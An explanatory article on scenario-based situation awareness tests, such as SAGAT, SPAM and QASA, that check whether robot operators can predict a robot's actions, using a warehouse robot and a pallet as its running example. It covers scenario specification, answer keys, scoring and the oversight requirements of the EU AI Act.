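# Testing whether operators know what a robot will do: scenario-based situation awareness tests

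## What it means for an operator to know what a robot will do

A scenario-based situation awareness test checks whether the person in charge of a robot knows what it will do in a given circumstance, such as whether a warehouse robot will stop, wait or reroute when a pallet blocks its aisle. The tester describes, simulates or stages the situation, asks the operator what the robot will do, and compares the answer with what it does. The idea of situation awareness, loosely "knowing what is going on", predates its use with robots. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997) traces the research of the late 1980s and early 1990s mostly to fighter aircraft. Robots complicate situation awareness because the operator must also keep track of a machine that selects its own actions.

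The operator is the person who supervises, directs or works with the robot and may have to intervene. The operator has to know the robot's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Engineers may have programmed the policy, or the robot may have learned it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, written a = π(s), where s is the state, π the policy and a the action. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy is to wait thirty seconds in front of an obstacle, then to take another aisle if one is free, and otherwise to stop and call for help. The state then has to include how long the robot has waited and whether another aisle is free, so an operator who sees only the pallet cannot work out what the robot will do.

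A mental model is the operator's lasting set of beliefs about how the robot works and decides. Habibian and colleagues include in it the person's estimate of what the robot has learned and their expectations of how it will behave once deployed. Their running example is a person who guides a robot arm through inserting one leg of a chair and then expects it to add the remaining legs. The arm has to produce movements that nobody showed it, and the person cannot tell from the demonstrations whether it will insert the other legs or break them.

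Mental models may also err in a consistent direction. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, note that people readily attribute thoughts and intentions to robots, which can lead them to overestimate the robots' abilities. A supervisor who has watched the robot steer around pallets for a month may think it recognises pallets, when it only detects something solid at bumper height.

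### The three levels of situation awareness

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, gave the standard definition in 1988. It has three parts: perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Researchers number these parts as levels. For the supervisor of the warehouse robot, a question at each level might be:

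- Level 1, perception: where is the robot, and what is in front of it?
- Level 2, comprehension: is the robot standing still because of the pallet, or because it has finished its job?
- Level 3, projection: what will the robot do when its thirty seconds run out?

Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, illustrate the levels with an air traffic controller. At level 1, the controller perceives which aircraft are in the airspace and where they are. At level 2, the controller also understands their intended courses and what the weather means for them. At level 3, the controller works out whether two courses will cross. The controller then acts, the aircraft move, and perception starts again, so a correct answer soon goes out of date. Green and colleagues count only information that is critical to the task. For a warehouse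 supervisor, that would include how long the robot has been standing still but not the brand of the pallet.

A person can do well at one level and badly at the next. Endsley and Jones point out that a novice may perceive the same elements as an expert but be much worse at putting them together. Experience can also lead to errors. An expert air traffic controller works quickly because expectations fill in much of the picture, but Green and colleagues warn that these expectations can make the expert miss an aircraft whose type does not match the flight strip.

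### Now, next, and under other conditions

A question about a robot can be about what it is doing now, what it will do next, or what it would do if conditions were different. Each kind of question requires different knowledge. To say what the robot is doing now, the operator needs to know the present state and the current action, and a decent display can show both. To say what it will do next, the operator usually has to forecast the coming state and know which action the policy π assigns to it. A what-if question supplies the state ("suppose a pallet blocked this aisle and every other aisle were full"), so the operator only has to work out the action. If the question describes the state fully, this requires only knowledge of π.

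An operator can have some of this knowledge without the rest. Just after the pallet falls, an operator who reads "rerouting" on the robot's display will answer correctly about its next move, but may not know what it would have done if the other aisles had been full. A colleague who knows the thirty-second rule but is looking at a different screen will answer that what-if question correctly and get the question about the next move wrong.

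The robot's movements can help an operator anticipate its next move in the same limited way. Mazzola and colleagues distinguish legible movement, which lets an observer work out the robot's goal, from predictable movement, which matches what an observer expects when the goal is already clear. A robot that swings early toward the side aisle is legible, so anyone watching can tell what it will do next, but the movement doesn't show how the robot would respond to a hypothetical pallet.

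An operator's knowledge of what a robot is doing now and will do next goes out of date within seconds, but knowledge of what it would do under other conditions can last from one shift to the next because it concerns the robot's policy. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes a similar distinction between people's picture of the situation, which they keep updating, and the "more static and general mental models" within which they update it. The report calls for research on human awareness of AI systems to cover projected actions as well as status and goals, because people cannot oversee a system effectively without knowing such things.

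The boundary between the mental model and the situation can shift, though. The National Academies committee observes that the division of work between person and machine was once stable enough to belong to the mental model. When tasks pass back and forth during the work, people have to track that division as part of the situation. Something similar should hold for a robot that keeps learning after deployment, because the correct answer to a what-if question about it may change within months.

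Operators also use their mental model to make the momentary projection. Endsley and Jones describe this as pattern matching, in which a person matches the present scene to the nearest prototype situation in long-term memory and uses that prototype's default values for whatever they cannot see. The match need not be exact, so an operator who has only seen the robot encounter pallets can still predict what it will do about a fallen ladder. The prediction can fail if the ladder lies too low for the sensor to detect.

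Endsley and Jones cite the air war in Vietnam as evidence that mental models matter. Most pilot losses there came within a pilot's first ten missions, which they attribute to new crews not yet having formed mental models. The losses fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the least able pilots would tend to be lost early even if no one's mental model improved.

### What "objective" means

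These tests are objective in the narrow sense that the tester scores each answer against a fact. If the operator answers that the robot will reroute and the robot waits, the answer is wrong, however sure the operator was. When operators rate their own awareness, the tester has only their opinion. Green and colleagues do not rank either type of measure above the other in general, because opinions about awareness are useful for some purposes. But for a system built to improve awareness, they want objective measures and a comparison with the system it replaces.

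To score operators' answers, testers need a record of the correct ones. They can pause the scenario to ask their questions, as the SAGAT procedure does in simulators, or they can collect accurate data on what happened soon after the event. For a question about the robot's next move, the tester can let the robot continue and see what it does. A what-if question takes more work because someone has to stage or simulate the condition, or derive the robot's action from its policy.

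Testers still have to decide which questions to ask, and Green and colleagues think the better measures are tailored to a particular role, system and mission. They describe a method called goal-directed task analysis. The analyst interviews people who know the job, then sets out the operator's goals, the decisions each goal involves, and what the operator must perceive, comprehend and project to decide well. For the warehouse supervisor, the goal might be to keep orders moving without injuring anyone, and one decision might be whether to send a worker into the aisle to clear the pallet. To make that decision, the supervisor must project whether the robot will start moving while the worker is there.

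A different analyst, interviewing different people, could produce a different list. The choice of scenarios matters at least as much. If a tester asks only about clear aisles, operators who don't know what the robot does when it meets a pallet may get high scores, even if the tester grades every answer accurately.

### Why performance is a poor substitute

Job performance is not a reliable measure of whether an operator knows what a robot will do, although using it would be simpler than asking questions. If the robot reroutes safely every time, supervisors will finish the shift with the same record whether or not they understand it. An operator who presses stop every time the robot hesitates will have few collisions but may learn nothing about its policy. Another operator may foresee exactly that the robot is about to turn into the loading lane but be too far from the stop button to intervene.

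Endsley and Jones report a 1990 air-combat study by Endsley in which situation awareness was significantly related to performance only among pilots with the technical and operational ability to use it. Pilots in the study who had poor awareness did not necessarily perform badly if they realised what they were missing and changed their behaviour. Green and colleagues call the link probabilistic, meaning that good awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee one. They advise testers not to infer awareness from performance alone.

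In an experiment by Endsley on people monitoring an automated system, comprehension, the second level of situation awareness, was lower under full automation than under partial automation or none. Judging the supervisors of a reliable robot by their results is therefore risky, because the robot can keep the results good while the supervisors' understanding declines.

Habibian and colleagues likewise separate performance from the mental model in their survey of measures for robots that learn from people. Performance includes how long the person spent teaching, how many inputs they gave and whether the robot completed the task. A teacher could do well on all of these without being able to predict how the robot arm will move.

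An operator's confidence also matters because it affects how they use what they know. Endsley and Jones describe four combinations of awareness and confidence. A person with good awareness and high confidence will most likely act, and act well, while a person with good awareness but low confidence will probably hold back and achieve little. A person who knows their awareness is poor will look for more information or act protectively, which may avert a bad outcome. Poor awareness with high confidence is the most dangerous combination, since that person tends to act boldly on a false picture and to draw others in. An example is a supervisor who is wrongly certain that the robot will wait and sends a worker into the aisle. If the robot had always happened to wait before, the supervisor's earlier record may have given no warning.

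### The legal demand for operator understanding

European law gives an official reason to measure all this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes certain sensitive uses and certain safety-relevant products. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, requires that these systems be provided to users in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Overseers must also be able to monitor a system's operation, including for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They can hardly recognise unexpected performance without some correct expectation of what the system normally does.

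Article 14 concerns what the system enables overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require operators to take a test, and it sets no pass mark. A manufacturer who wants to show that overseers can understand a robot's limits still needs evidence, and a record of operators correctly predicting what the robot will do is more direct evidence than a thorough manual.

Article 14 does not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products.

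The same regulation also moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where Article 14 applies directly, so Article 14 itself will not cover a warehouse robot whose AI is high-risk only because the robot is machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules, including those on human oversight. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

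## How situation awareness tests put questions to an operator

To test whether a warehouse supervisor can predict what a robot will do, a tester has to ask before the robot does it. Once the robot has driven round a pallet, for example, the supervisor can simply report what happened. Human-factors researchers therefore question operators while they work, using probe questions, which are factual questions with checkable answers. The techniques differ in whether operators can see their displays while answering and in how testers score the answers.

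### SAGAT: stopping the simulation

Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in the late 1980s, and its early users mostly worked with fighter-aircraft simulators. A test runs like this:

1. The tester works out what the operator needs to know to do the job, for example through a goal-directed task analysis.
2. The tester turns that list into questions about perception, comprehension and projection.
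3. The operator practises. Three to five practice stops are usually enough.
4. In the test itself, the simulation freezes at random moments. None comes in the first three to five minutes, while the operator is still building up a picture, and no two come within a minute of each other.
5. The displays go blank, and the operator answers a random selection of the questions, guessing where unsure.
6. After a fixed time, for instance two minutes, the simulation resumes, whether or not the operator has finished.
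7. The tester scores the answers against the simulator's record.

Researchers call this kind of question a freeze probe. The tester marks each answer right or wrong and counts a skipped question as wrong. For a quantity such as speed, the tester sets a tolerance in advance, perhaps ten miles an hour either way. When the computer has no record of the right answer, as with some questions about what the situation meant, an expert observer who could see everything supplies it. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers per question were enough to compare two designs. If a fifteen-minute run has three freezes and the tester asks the same question at each one, each design needs ten to twenty runs, spread over all the participants.

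If the simulation freezes when the warehouse robot has stood in front of a pallet for twelve seconds, the tester might ask, "A minute from now, will the robot be waiting here, driving down another aisle, or standing still and calling for help?" The supervisor of an aircraft can often answer a projection question by extending the aircraft's present course. Because the robot isn't moving, its supervisor has to remember whether another aisle was free and then apply the thirty-second rule.

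A wrong answer can therefore come from a gap in either kind of knowledge, and the tester needs a second question to tell which. Suppose the supervisor wrongly expects the robot to call for help. If the supervisor correctly recalls that aisle 7 was free, they probably don't know the rule. If they wrongly recall that it was full, they know the rule but their picture of the warehouse is out of date.

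The answer key, the record of what the robot does in the scenario, also takes more work than a record of positions. At the moment of the freeze the robot has not yet acted. If the tester simply lets the simulation run on, the supervisor may press stop as soon as the screen comes back, and then the predicted action never happens. One remedy is to save the state at the freeze and run a copy forward with nobody intervening. (A robot that acts differently from run to run needs a more elaborate key.)

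Stopping people might change how they work. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no stop. In the rest, they knew they might be stopped, and in half of those they were stopped for two minutes. Neither their kills nor their losses differed significantly between the conditions. This is some evidence against a large effect, but six pilots are too few to rule out a modest one.

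However, Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, cite an experiment by McGowan and Banbury in which interruptions made people worse at a driving test of hazard perception. Supervising a robot is arguably closer to that test than to air combat, since much of the job is watching for trouble that has not started yet. A cautious tester can run half the trials without stops and compare performance.

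Freezing a real robot is harder than freezing a simulated one. Green and colleagues suggest that testers of military systems who can't use a simulator stage an excursion of less than a day with planned pauses. A warehouse could do the same in a closed-off aisle. The tester would also have to pause the robot's thirty-second timer, or the robot would resume in a different state from the one in the question.

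Questions can also direct an operator's attention. A supervisor who has just answered a question about a worker in the aisle will look for the worker as soon as the screen comes back. SAGAT guards against this cueing by drawing questions at random from a full set, including ones that seem unimportant at the time. Without the random draw, operators may seem more aware of one thing only because the questions shifted their attention from something else.

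That protection is weaker in a test about a robot's next action. The tester needs many answers to the same question, and by the third time the supervisor will be expecting it. Random timing is also a problem, because most random freezes will happen while the robot is driving down a clear aisle. To test questions about pallets, the tester has to set up encounters with them and vary the delay between each encounter and the freeze, because participants in earlier studies worked out the pattern when freezes always followed a particular event.

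### SPAM: leaving the displays on

Operators must answer from memory because the displays are blank, so a SAGAT score reflects what they hold in mind when the simulation stops. Forgetting during the stop seems to be a minor problem, since Endsley found that people could still answer five or six minutes into a freeze. The more serious objection is that operators may never have needed to memorise the answer. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) note in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* that air traffic controllers are sometimes surprisingly poor at recalling information that is normally in plain view. A controller does not need to remember an aircraft's call sign if they know where to find it when they want to talk to the pilot.

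The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso's group introduced in 1995, follows from that objection. The displays stay on and the operator keeps working. The tester signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when they have time, and the tester records the answer and how long it took. Most answers are correct because the operator can look them up, so the main measure is the time taken to answer correctly. SPAM therefore treats awareness as including what the operator can find quickly as well as what they remember.

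Durso and colleagues tried both techniques on twelve air traffic control instructors, who averaged almost nineteen years in the field. In the SPAM condition, the question came by telephone. Some questions were about the present ("Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?") and some about the future, such as whether two named aircraft would come into conflict. The instructors took almost ten seconds to pick up the phone and about four more to answer. SPAM testers treat the two times separately, because a long delay before picking up suggests that the operator is busy, while one after hearing the question suggests that the answer was hard to find or work out.

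The warehouse supervisor's phone might ring while the robot is standing in front of the pallet, and the caller might ask, "Will it take another aisle within the next minute, yes or no?" The meaning of the response time depends on what the screen shows. If it shows "rerouting in 18 seconds", a quick answer shows only that the supervisor can find the robot's plan, which is worth knowing if supervisors will always have that screen. If it shows only robots, pallets and aisles, the supervisor has to find a free aisle and apply the thirty-second rule, and the response time includes both steps. Neither screen shows the answer to a what-if question, so the supervisor has to work it out.

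The robot also keeps going while the supervisor thinks. At the instructors' pace, a question takes about fourteen seconds from the first ring to the answer. If the robot had twelve seconds left on its timer at the first ring, it would move off before the supervisor answered, and the supervisor could answer by looking. The tester has to ask early enough that the answer comes before the robot's decision, or discard the answer.

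Interrupting operators with questions can still hurt their performance when they choose the moment. Air traffic control students in a realistic simulation did worse just after SPAM questions than just before them, and worse than during the same periods in runs without questions. A telephone call also cues operators as much as a frozen screen does.

The instructors' results are a reason to separate questions about the present from questions about the future. Durso and colleagues counted the control actions each instructor still had to carry out when the scenario ended, where fewer actions meant more efficient control. Instructors who correctly answered more of the freeze probes about the future had fewer actions left, while those who correctly answered more of the probes about the present had more. Four instructors who did well on the present but badly on the future finished with an average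 of 24 actions left, compared with 8 for the two who showed the opposite pattern.

Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers may attend to the present at the expense of the future. The evidence is tentative because the study had twelve participants, with only two in the better group. Still, it takes little effort to score questions about the present and the future separately. Separate scores would reveal a supervisor who watches the robot's position closely but gets its next move wrong, which a respectable average score might hide.

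### QASA: true or false

Operators can also guess, and SAGAT testers encourage them to, because experienced people fill gaps with sensible defaults that are part of what they know. On a question with three options, a blind guess will be right a third of the time. Guessing can be far more successful when the robot usually does the same thing. If a stopped robot is still waiting a minute later nine times out of ten, a supervisor who always answers "waiting" scores 90 per cent without knowing when it will do something else.

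Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA) deals with this by borrowing signal detection theory, a method that psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. The tester presents statements about the situation, typically half of them true, and the operator marks each one true or false. There are four possible outcomes:

- a hit, when the operator accepts a true statement
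- a miss, when the operator rejects a true statement
- a false alarm, when the operator accepts a false statement
- a correct rejection, when the operator rejects a false statement.

The hit rate H is the share of true statements that the operator accepts, and the false alarm rate F is the share of false statements that the operator accepts. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is

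d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 lies exactly in the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84 per cent of the curve lies below +1 and about 16 per cent below −1. An operator with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16 therefore has a d' of about 1 − (−1), or 2.0. An operator who accepts true and false statements equally often has a d' of 0.

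The model behind the formula comes from *QUASA* (Edgar, Smith and colleagues, 2000), which first presented the technique, under a slightly different name. Statements vary in how familiar they seem to the operator. True statements tend to seem more familiar than false ones, but the two ranges overlap. The operator can't tell which range a statement comes from, so they set a cut-off and accept as true any statement that seems more familiar than that. Someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat, for example, will set a very high cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes how often the operator says "true", but not the distance between the two ranges, which d' measures.

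A common measure of where the cut-off lies is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It is negative for people who tend to answer "true" and positive for people who tend to answer "false". The table gives invented results for four supervisors who each judged 25 true and 25 false statements about a robot.

| Supervisor | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Correct overall | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
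| No leaning | 21 | 4 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Leans towards "true" | 23 | 7 | 82% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Leans towards "false" | 18 | 2 | 82% | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| Knows nothing, usually says "true" | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0 | −0.8 |

The first three know the robot equally well, although one misses seven true statements and another only two. The fourth scores 50 per cent only because the tester used as many false statements as true ones. If 40 of the 50 statements had been true, the same habit would have earned 68 per cent, and d' would still be 0. McGuinness (2004) raises this problem in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, noting that a percentage of correct answers mixes up what people know with how they answer when they are unsure.

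An operator's tendency to accept or reject statements can matter in its own right. Edgar, Smith and colleagues tried their technique in a wargame on a scale model of German countryside, with four commanders on one side and umpires playing the enemy. In one run, a commander with a reasonable awareness score strongly tended to accept statements as true, and the researchers concluded that he or she "saw enemy forces everywhere". A robot supervisor with the same tendency might accept every statement that the robot is about to move, and keep stopping it unnecessarily. Another commander scored almost perfectly on statements about what was where, but got only average marks on statements about what would happen next. These examples each rest on a few answers from one person, so they illustrate the scoring more than they support it.

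In practice d' has some awkward features. If an operator accepts every true statement or rejects every false one, z is infinite and the tester has to patch the numbers. The measure also assumes that both ranges of familiarity follow normal curves of equal spread. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues prefer an alternative called A', which copes better with small numbers of answers. When H is at least as large as F, it is

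A' = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

A score of 0.5 means that the operator can't tell true statements from false ones, and 1 is perfect. Rates of 0.84 and 0.16 give about 0.90. Edgar and colleagues pair this score with a measure of response bias called B'', though they concede that both measures rest on assumptions. It is hard to use many statements, because each extra one disturbs the operator's work a little more. Edgar and colleagues treat 20 per scenario as the minimum. Even then, with ten true and ten false, a single changed answer moves one of the rates by 0.1.

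A statement about the warehouse robot might be "The robot will take another aisle within the next minute". The supervisor who always expects it to wait will reject this every time, and so will have no false alarms and no hits, the pattern of someone who can't tell a stop that ends in rerouting from one that doesn't. To detect this, the tester has to make the statement true about as often as it is false, by staging many more reroutings than a normal shift would bring. The score then measures whether the supervisor can tell the two kinds of stop apart, not how often the supervisor would be right on an ordinary day.

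Writing the false statements is the difficult part. In an example from Edgar and colleagues, if a pilot ought to know their height to within 50 metres, a fair false statement could be wrong by 51. Few supervisors would need to know that "The robot waits thirty-five seconds before it reroutes" is false, but anyone sending a worker into the aisle would need to know that "It waits five seconds" is false. The false action must also be plausible, because rejecting "The robot will climb over the pallet" shows little about what a supervisor knows. A supervisor can also correctly reject "The robot will keep waiting" without knowing what it will do instead, and a question with several options would show this.

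Edgar and colleagues show how a tester might weed out bad statements. A senior fire officer wrote 42 statements about a simulated factory fire, two firefighters rated how important each one was, and 35 serving firefighters then answered them. Guessing would give about 50 per cent correct, but only about 10 per cent were right about the statement "There was only a small amount of storage", which suggests that the firefighters and the officer had different ideas of "small". The researchers dropped it, along with ten statements that the raters disagreed about or thought unimportant. A robot tester should be careful with this method. If nine supervisors in ten are wrong about what the robot will do, the wording may be at fault, or the robot may be doing something that nobody expects, which is what the test is meant to find.

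The firefighters' answers raise another difficulty. Getting one statement right did not predict whether a firefighter would get the others right. The usual index of consistency, which approaches 1 when answers to a test's items are closely related, was −0.01. Edgar and colleagues leave open whether answers to statements about a situation should be related at all. If they need not be, a single total hides a good deal, and a supervisor's score on "what will the robot do about a pallet" should be reported separately.

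The tester can present QASA statements during a freeze, while the operator works, or afterwards. Asking afterwards avoids the interruption but relies more on memory. Asking during the work raises the problem of cueing again, so Edgar and colleagues suggest mixing in masking statements on other matters and not scoring them. In the wargame, the statements reached the commanders as requests from headquarters to confirm information, and the players seemed quite comfortable with the idea that headquarters was ill-informed. A warehouse tester could present the questions as queries from the dispatch office.

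Operators also rate their confidence in each answer. The 2018 version uses a four-point scale from "guess" to "certain". McGuinness describes a simple check that subtracts the proportion of correct answers from the average confidence, with both on the same scale. A positive result means the operator is overconfident. The ratings can also identify a supervisor who is certain that the robot will wait when it will not.

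To test whether QASA scores respond to a loss of awareness, Edgar and colleagues ran an experiment in which they controlled the loss. They showed 64 people a series of 104 abstract pictures and asked whether each belonged to a hidden category, such as pictures with three lines and a red patch. Participants learned the category from feedback after each answer. Halfway through, the researchers changed the category without telling them. Among the 45 people who had learned the first category well enough, awareness scores dropped after the switch, and confidence fell slightly later.

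Participants who went back to accepting pictures fairly readily tended to recover their awareness, while those who kept rejecting them mostly did not. The researchers chose these two groups after looking at the data, and the final difference in awareness between them was barely significant (p = 0.049), so this explanation for the recovery is tentative. The evidence for the drop itself is clearer. A supervisor whose robot gets a software update overnight is in much the same position as these participants, but has fewer chances to notice the change because the robot may meet only a handful of pallets in a shift.

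## What a scenario must specify before a question has a right answer

SAGAT, SPAM and QASA all score answers against facts, so they only work if each question has one right answer. Questions about what a robot will do next often don't have a single right answer. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to develop their own scenarios and questions when they adapted SAGAT for people supervising self-driving vehicles.

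Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004), in *Evaluation of a Human-Robot Interface*, outlined a method for judging the interfaces of robotic vehicles by the situation awareness of the vehicles' supervisors. *Implementation of a situation awareness assessment tool for evaluation of human-robot interfaces* (2005) describes two experiments used to refine the test. In a third experiment, the researchers applied the refined test to a graphical interface they had built, to check how sensitive the test was.

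A question about a robotic vehicle can easily be ambiguous. Suppose the vehicle is in the right lane, there is debris in the left lane, and the tester asks what the vehicle will do next. One supervisor might say it will drive on because its lane is clear, while another might say it will slow down because a cautious vehicle slows near any obstacle. Even a perception question such as "Is there an obstacle ahead?" would have two defensible answers, since the debris is on the road but not in the vehicle's path.

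Supervisors of such vehicles may also miss part of what happens. Scholtz (2004) analysed data from arid and wooded terrain in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* and concluded that one operator could feasibly control two robots. An operator could also control one robot while doing another task, but keeping the operator aware of the robot would be a problem. An operator who looks back at the screen after ten seconds may not know whether the vehicle has already slowed for the debris, and so may be unable to say what it will do next.

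### What the debris question leaves open

Research on automated driving distinguishes a scene from a scenario. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial et al., 2021) describes a scene as a snapshot of the road, the surroundings and everything that moves, and a scenario as the way one scene develops into others. "Debris in the left lane, vehicle in the right" describes only part of a scene. The tester has to specify the rest of the scene and some of what happens afterwards before a question about the vehicle's next action has one right answer. The debris example suggests eight such scenario assumptions.

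A scenario must specify the starting state. A vehicle travelling fast, ten metres from debris, has fewer options than one that has just pulled away from a traffic light. The state may include details a snapshot doesn't show, such as how long a warehouse robot has already waited. The state can also depend on the robot's earlier work. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, jobs depend on the state left by earlier jobs in the same run.

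The answer also depends on what the robot's sensors detect, which may not be what the operator sees. A person might notice a flattened cardboard box that the vehicle's sensors miss. Lighting can matter too. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested a low-cost robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations to put a green ball in a basket. With one type of learned policy, the arm started moving in 16 of 50 attempts in bright light but in only 2 of 50 in dim light. A question about whether this arm will start therefore needs to specify how bright the room is.

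The tester must also specify the robot's goal and operating mode. If the vehicle is about to turn left, the debris is in the lane it needs. If the vehicle has handed over control, the question is about what the human driver will do.

A new software version or retraining can change the right answer while everything on the screen looks the same. Cowling trained four models on the same 200 demonstrations with the same settings, so they differed only in the randomness of training. In ten attempts with each model, the arm failed to start 8, 7, 4 and 0 times. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) addresses this with a phrase in some of its test questions, one of which is whether a robot can chop birch wood "with its current decision-making strategy".

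A scenario must also specify what the operator and any other people and machines will do. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) specifies the participant's action in some of its questions. Thirty people worked alongside a robot dog in a mock search-and-rescue task, and one question was "If you remain stationary, could the robot collide with you?" Without the first clause, the answer would depend on where the participant was about to walk. The word "could" is still rather vague, because even a robot that will almost certainly turn away could collide with someone.

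A scenario must also specify a time horizon. The vehicle may do nothing about the debris in the next two seconds but slow down, pass it and speed up again within thirty. Cowling gave the arm thirty seconds per attempt and counted anything unfinished as a failure. Nine attempts ended with the arm still holding a ball, so someone who had predicted a delivery might have been wrong by only a few seconds.

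The tester also has to define what counts as one action. Scholtz and Bahrami, in *Human-Robot Interaction*, let 20 students play with a robot dog and found that they had trouble telling when a behaviour had ended. The dog looked for a pink ball and walked to it as long as the ball was visible, and some students did not realise that only removing the ball would end this. Cowling counted the arm as having "started" if a joint had moved at least 60 degrees. No attempt fell between 47 and 108 degrees, so any threshold between those values would have given the same results.

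### Rewriting the pallet question

The question "What will the robot do if a pallet blocks the aisle?" has no single answer, even for a supervisor who knows the warehouse robot's thirty-second rule.

Suppose the robot is driving down aisle 6 in automatic mode and will reach a pallet in five seconds. Its destination is at the far end, aisle 7 is free, nobody intervenes, and the question covers the next minute. The table changes one assumption at a time.

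| Assumption | Change | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | It stops, waits thirty seconds and takes aisle 7 |
| Starting state | Every other aisle is full | It stops, waits thirty seconds and calls for help |
| Sensors | The pallet is broken and lies too low to detect | It drives into the pallet |
| Goal | Its destination is a shelf just before the pallet | It stops at the shelf |
| Operating mode | A worker is driving it by remote control | It does whatever the worker chooses |
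| Software version | An update has removed the wait | It stops and takes aisle 7 at once |
| Other people | A worker clears the pallet after ten seconds | It carries on down aisle 6 |
| Time horizon | The question covers only the next twenty seconds | It stops and waits |
| What counts as one action | Only the first change of movement counts | It stops |

A tester who has one of these cases in mind will mark the other answers wrong, although the supervisors who gave them may know the robot perfectly well. A version with only one right answer might read:

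> Robot 4 is in automatic mode, running this month's software, and is taking a box to the far end of aisle 6. It has been standing in front of a pallet for ten seconds, and its sensor detects the pallet. Aisle 7 is free and will stay free. For the next minute, nobody will move the pallet, give the robot a command or get in its way, and all its parts will work normally. Which of these will it do first in that minute: start driving towards aisle 7, call for help, push forward into the pallet, or none of these?

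The right answer is that the robot will start driving towards aisle 7, which it will do in twenty seconds. The last two sentences specify the time horizon and define what counts as an action. A tester can check the wording by asking engineers who know the policy to find a second defensible answer. If they find one, the question needs another condition.

### Where the answer key comes from

To score an operator's answer, the tester needs to know what the robot will do. The most direct way to find out is to run the robot in the scenario and record what it does, but one run may not be enough because the robot may do something else next time. Cowling tested trained models twice on the same ten ball placements, which gave 120 pairs of attempts. In 40 pairs, one attempt succeeded and the other failed. About 44 pairs would have differed if the placement had made no difference and each attempt had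 been an independent draw at the model's average success rate. The result of the first attempt was therefore not much better than the model's average success rate for predicting the second.

The record of a run can also be wrong. Cowling's operator scored each attempt as it happened, and recordings later contradicted 27 of 1,340 entries, ten of which were results entered in the wrong row. This mistake leaves the robot's overall success rate unchanged but gives the tester the wrong answer for two scenarios.

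Simulation is cheaper and lets the tester stage a collision without hurting anyone, but its results may vary as well. Chance and colleagues repeated identical encounters between cars and pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator that runs on a game engine. Positions strayed from their average by up to 59 centimetres, enough to change the answer to "Will the car hit the pedestrian?" The deviation stayed within one centimetre only when the computer ran at 75 per cent of capacity or less and the simulation ended at the first collision. The robot's own software can add to the variation. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), fluctuating computing times and communication delays can make a robot act differently under the same instruction and starting conditions.

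A simulator can also produce the same wrong result every time. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that real and simulated runs from the same starting conditions are unlikely to correlate highly. To address this, the researchers simulate twenty starting positions within a two-centimetre square around the real one and average the results. The average is a steadier estimate of how well the robot does from roughly that position, but scoring an operator's answer about one particular run still requires the correct answer for that run.

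For a programmed robot, the tester can read the policy. The tester can answer the pallet question from the thirty-second rule, provided they apply it to the state stored in the robot's computer. If the robot's map still lists aisle 7 as full, the robot will call for help even though the aisle is empty. Another rule may take priority, such as one that sends the robot to charge when its battery is low.

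A learned policy has no such rule to read, and the largest model in Cowling's study has more than four billion numerical weights. The training data can mislead too. People had shown the arm how to move the ball, yet under one policy it failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. The demonstrations typically began with almost three seconds without movement, and the simplest explanation is that the policy had learned to stay still. After Cowling cut these openings and retrained the policy, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. Someone writing the answer key from a description of the demonstrations would probably have missed the original policy's failure to start.

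Expert judgement is useful where the answer depends on interpretation, such as whether debris in the next lane is a hazard. But an expert may have a mistaken mental model of the robot, and the test will penalise operators whose model is correct. Having two experts answer separately will reveal where they disagree, but not a mistake they share.

Qu and colleagues avoided most of these problems by controlling the robot themselves. A researcher drove the robot dog along a set path on a timetable, and the team adjusted the length of participants' tasks so that the dog was in the right place for each question. This gave them a reliable answer key. But the answers show how well people followed the dog's movements and the display, and are little evidence of whether they could predict a robot that chooses its own route.

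### Scoring predictions about a robot that varies

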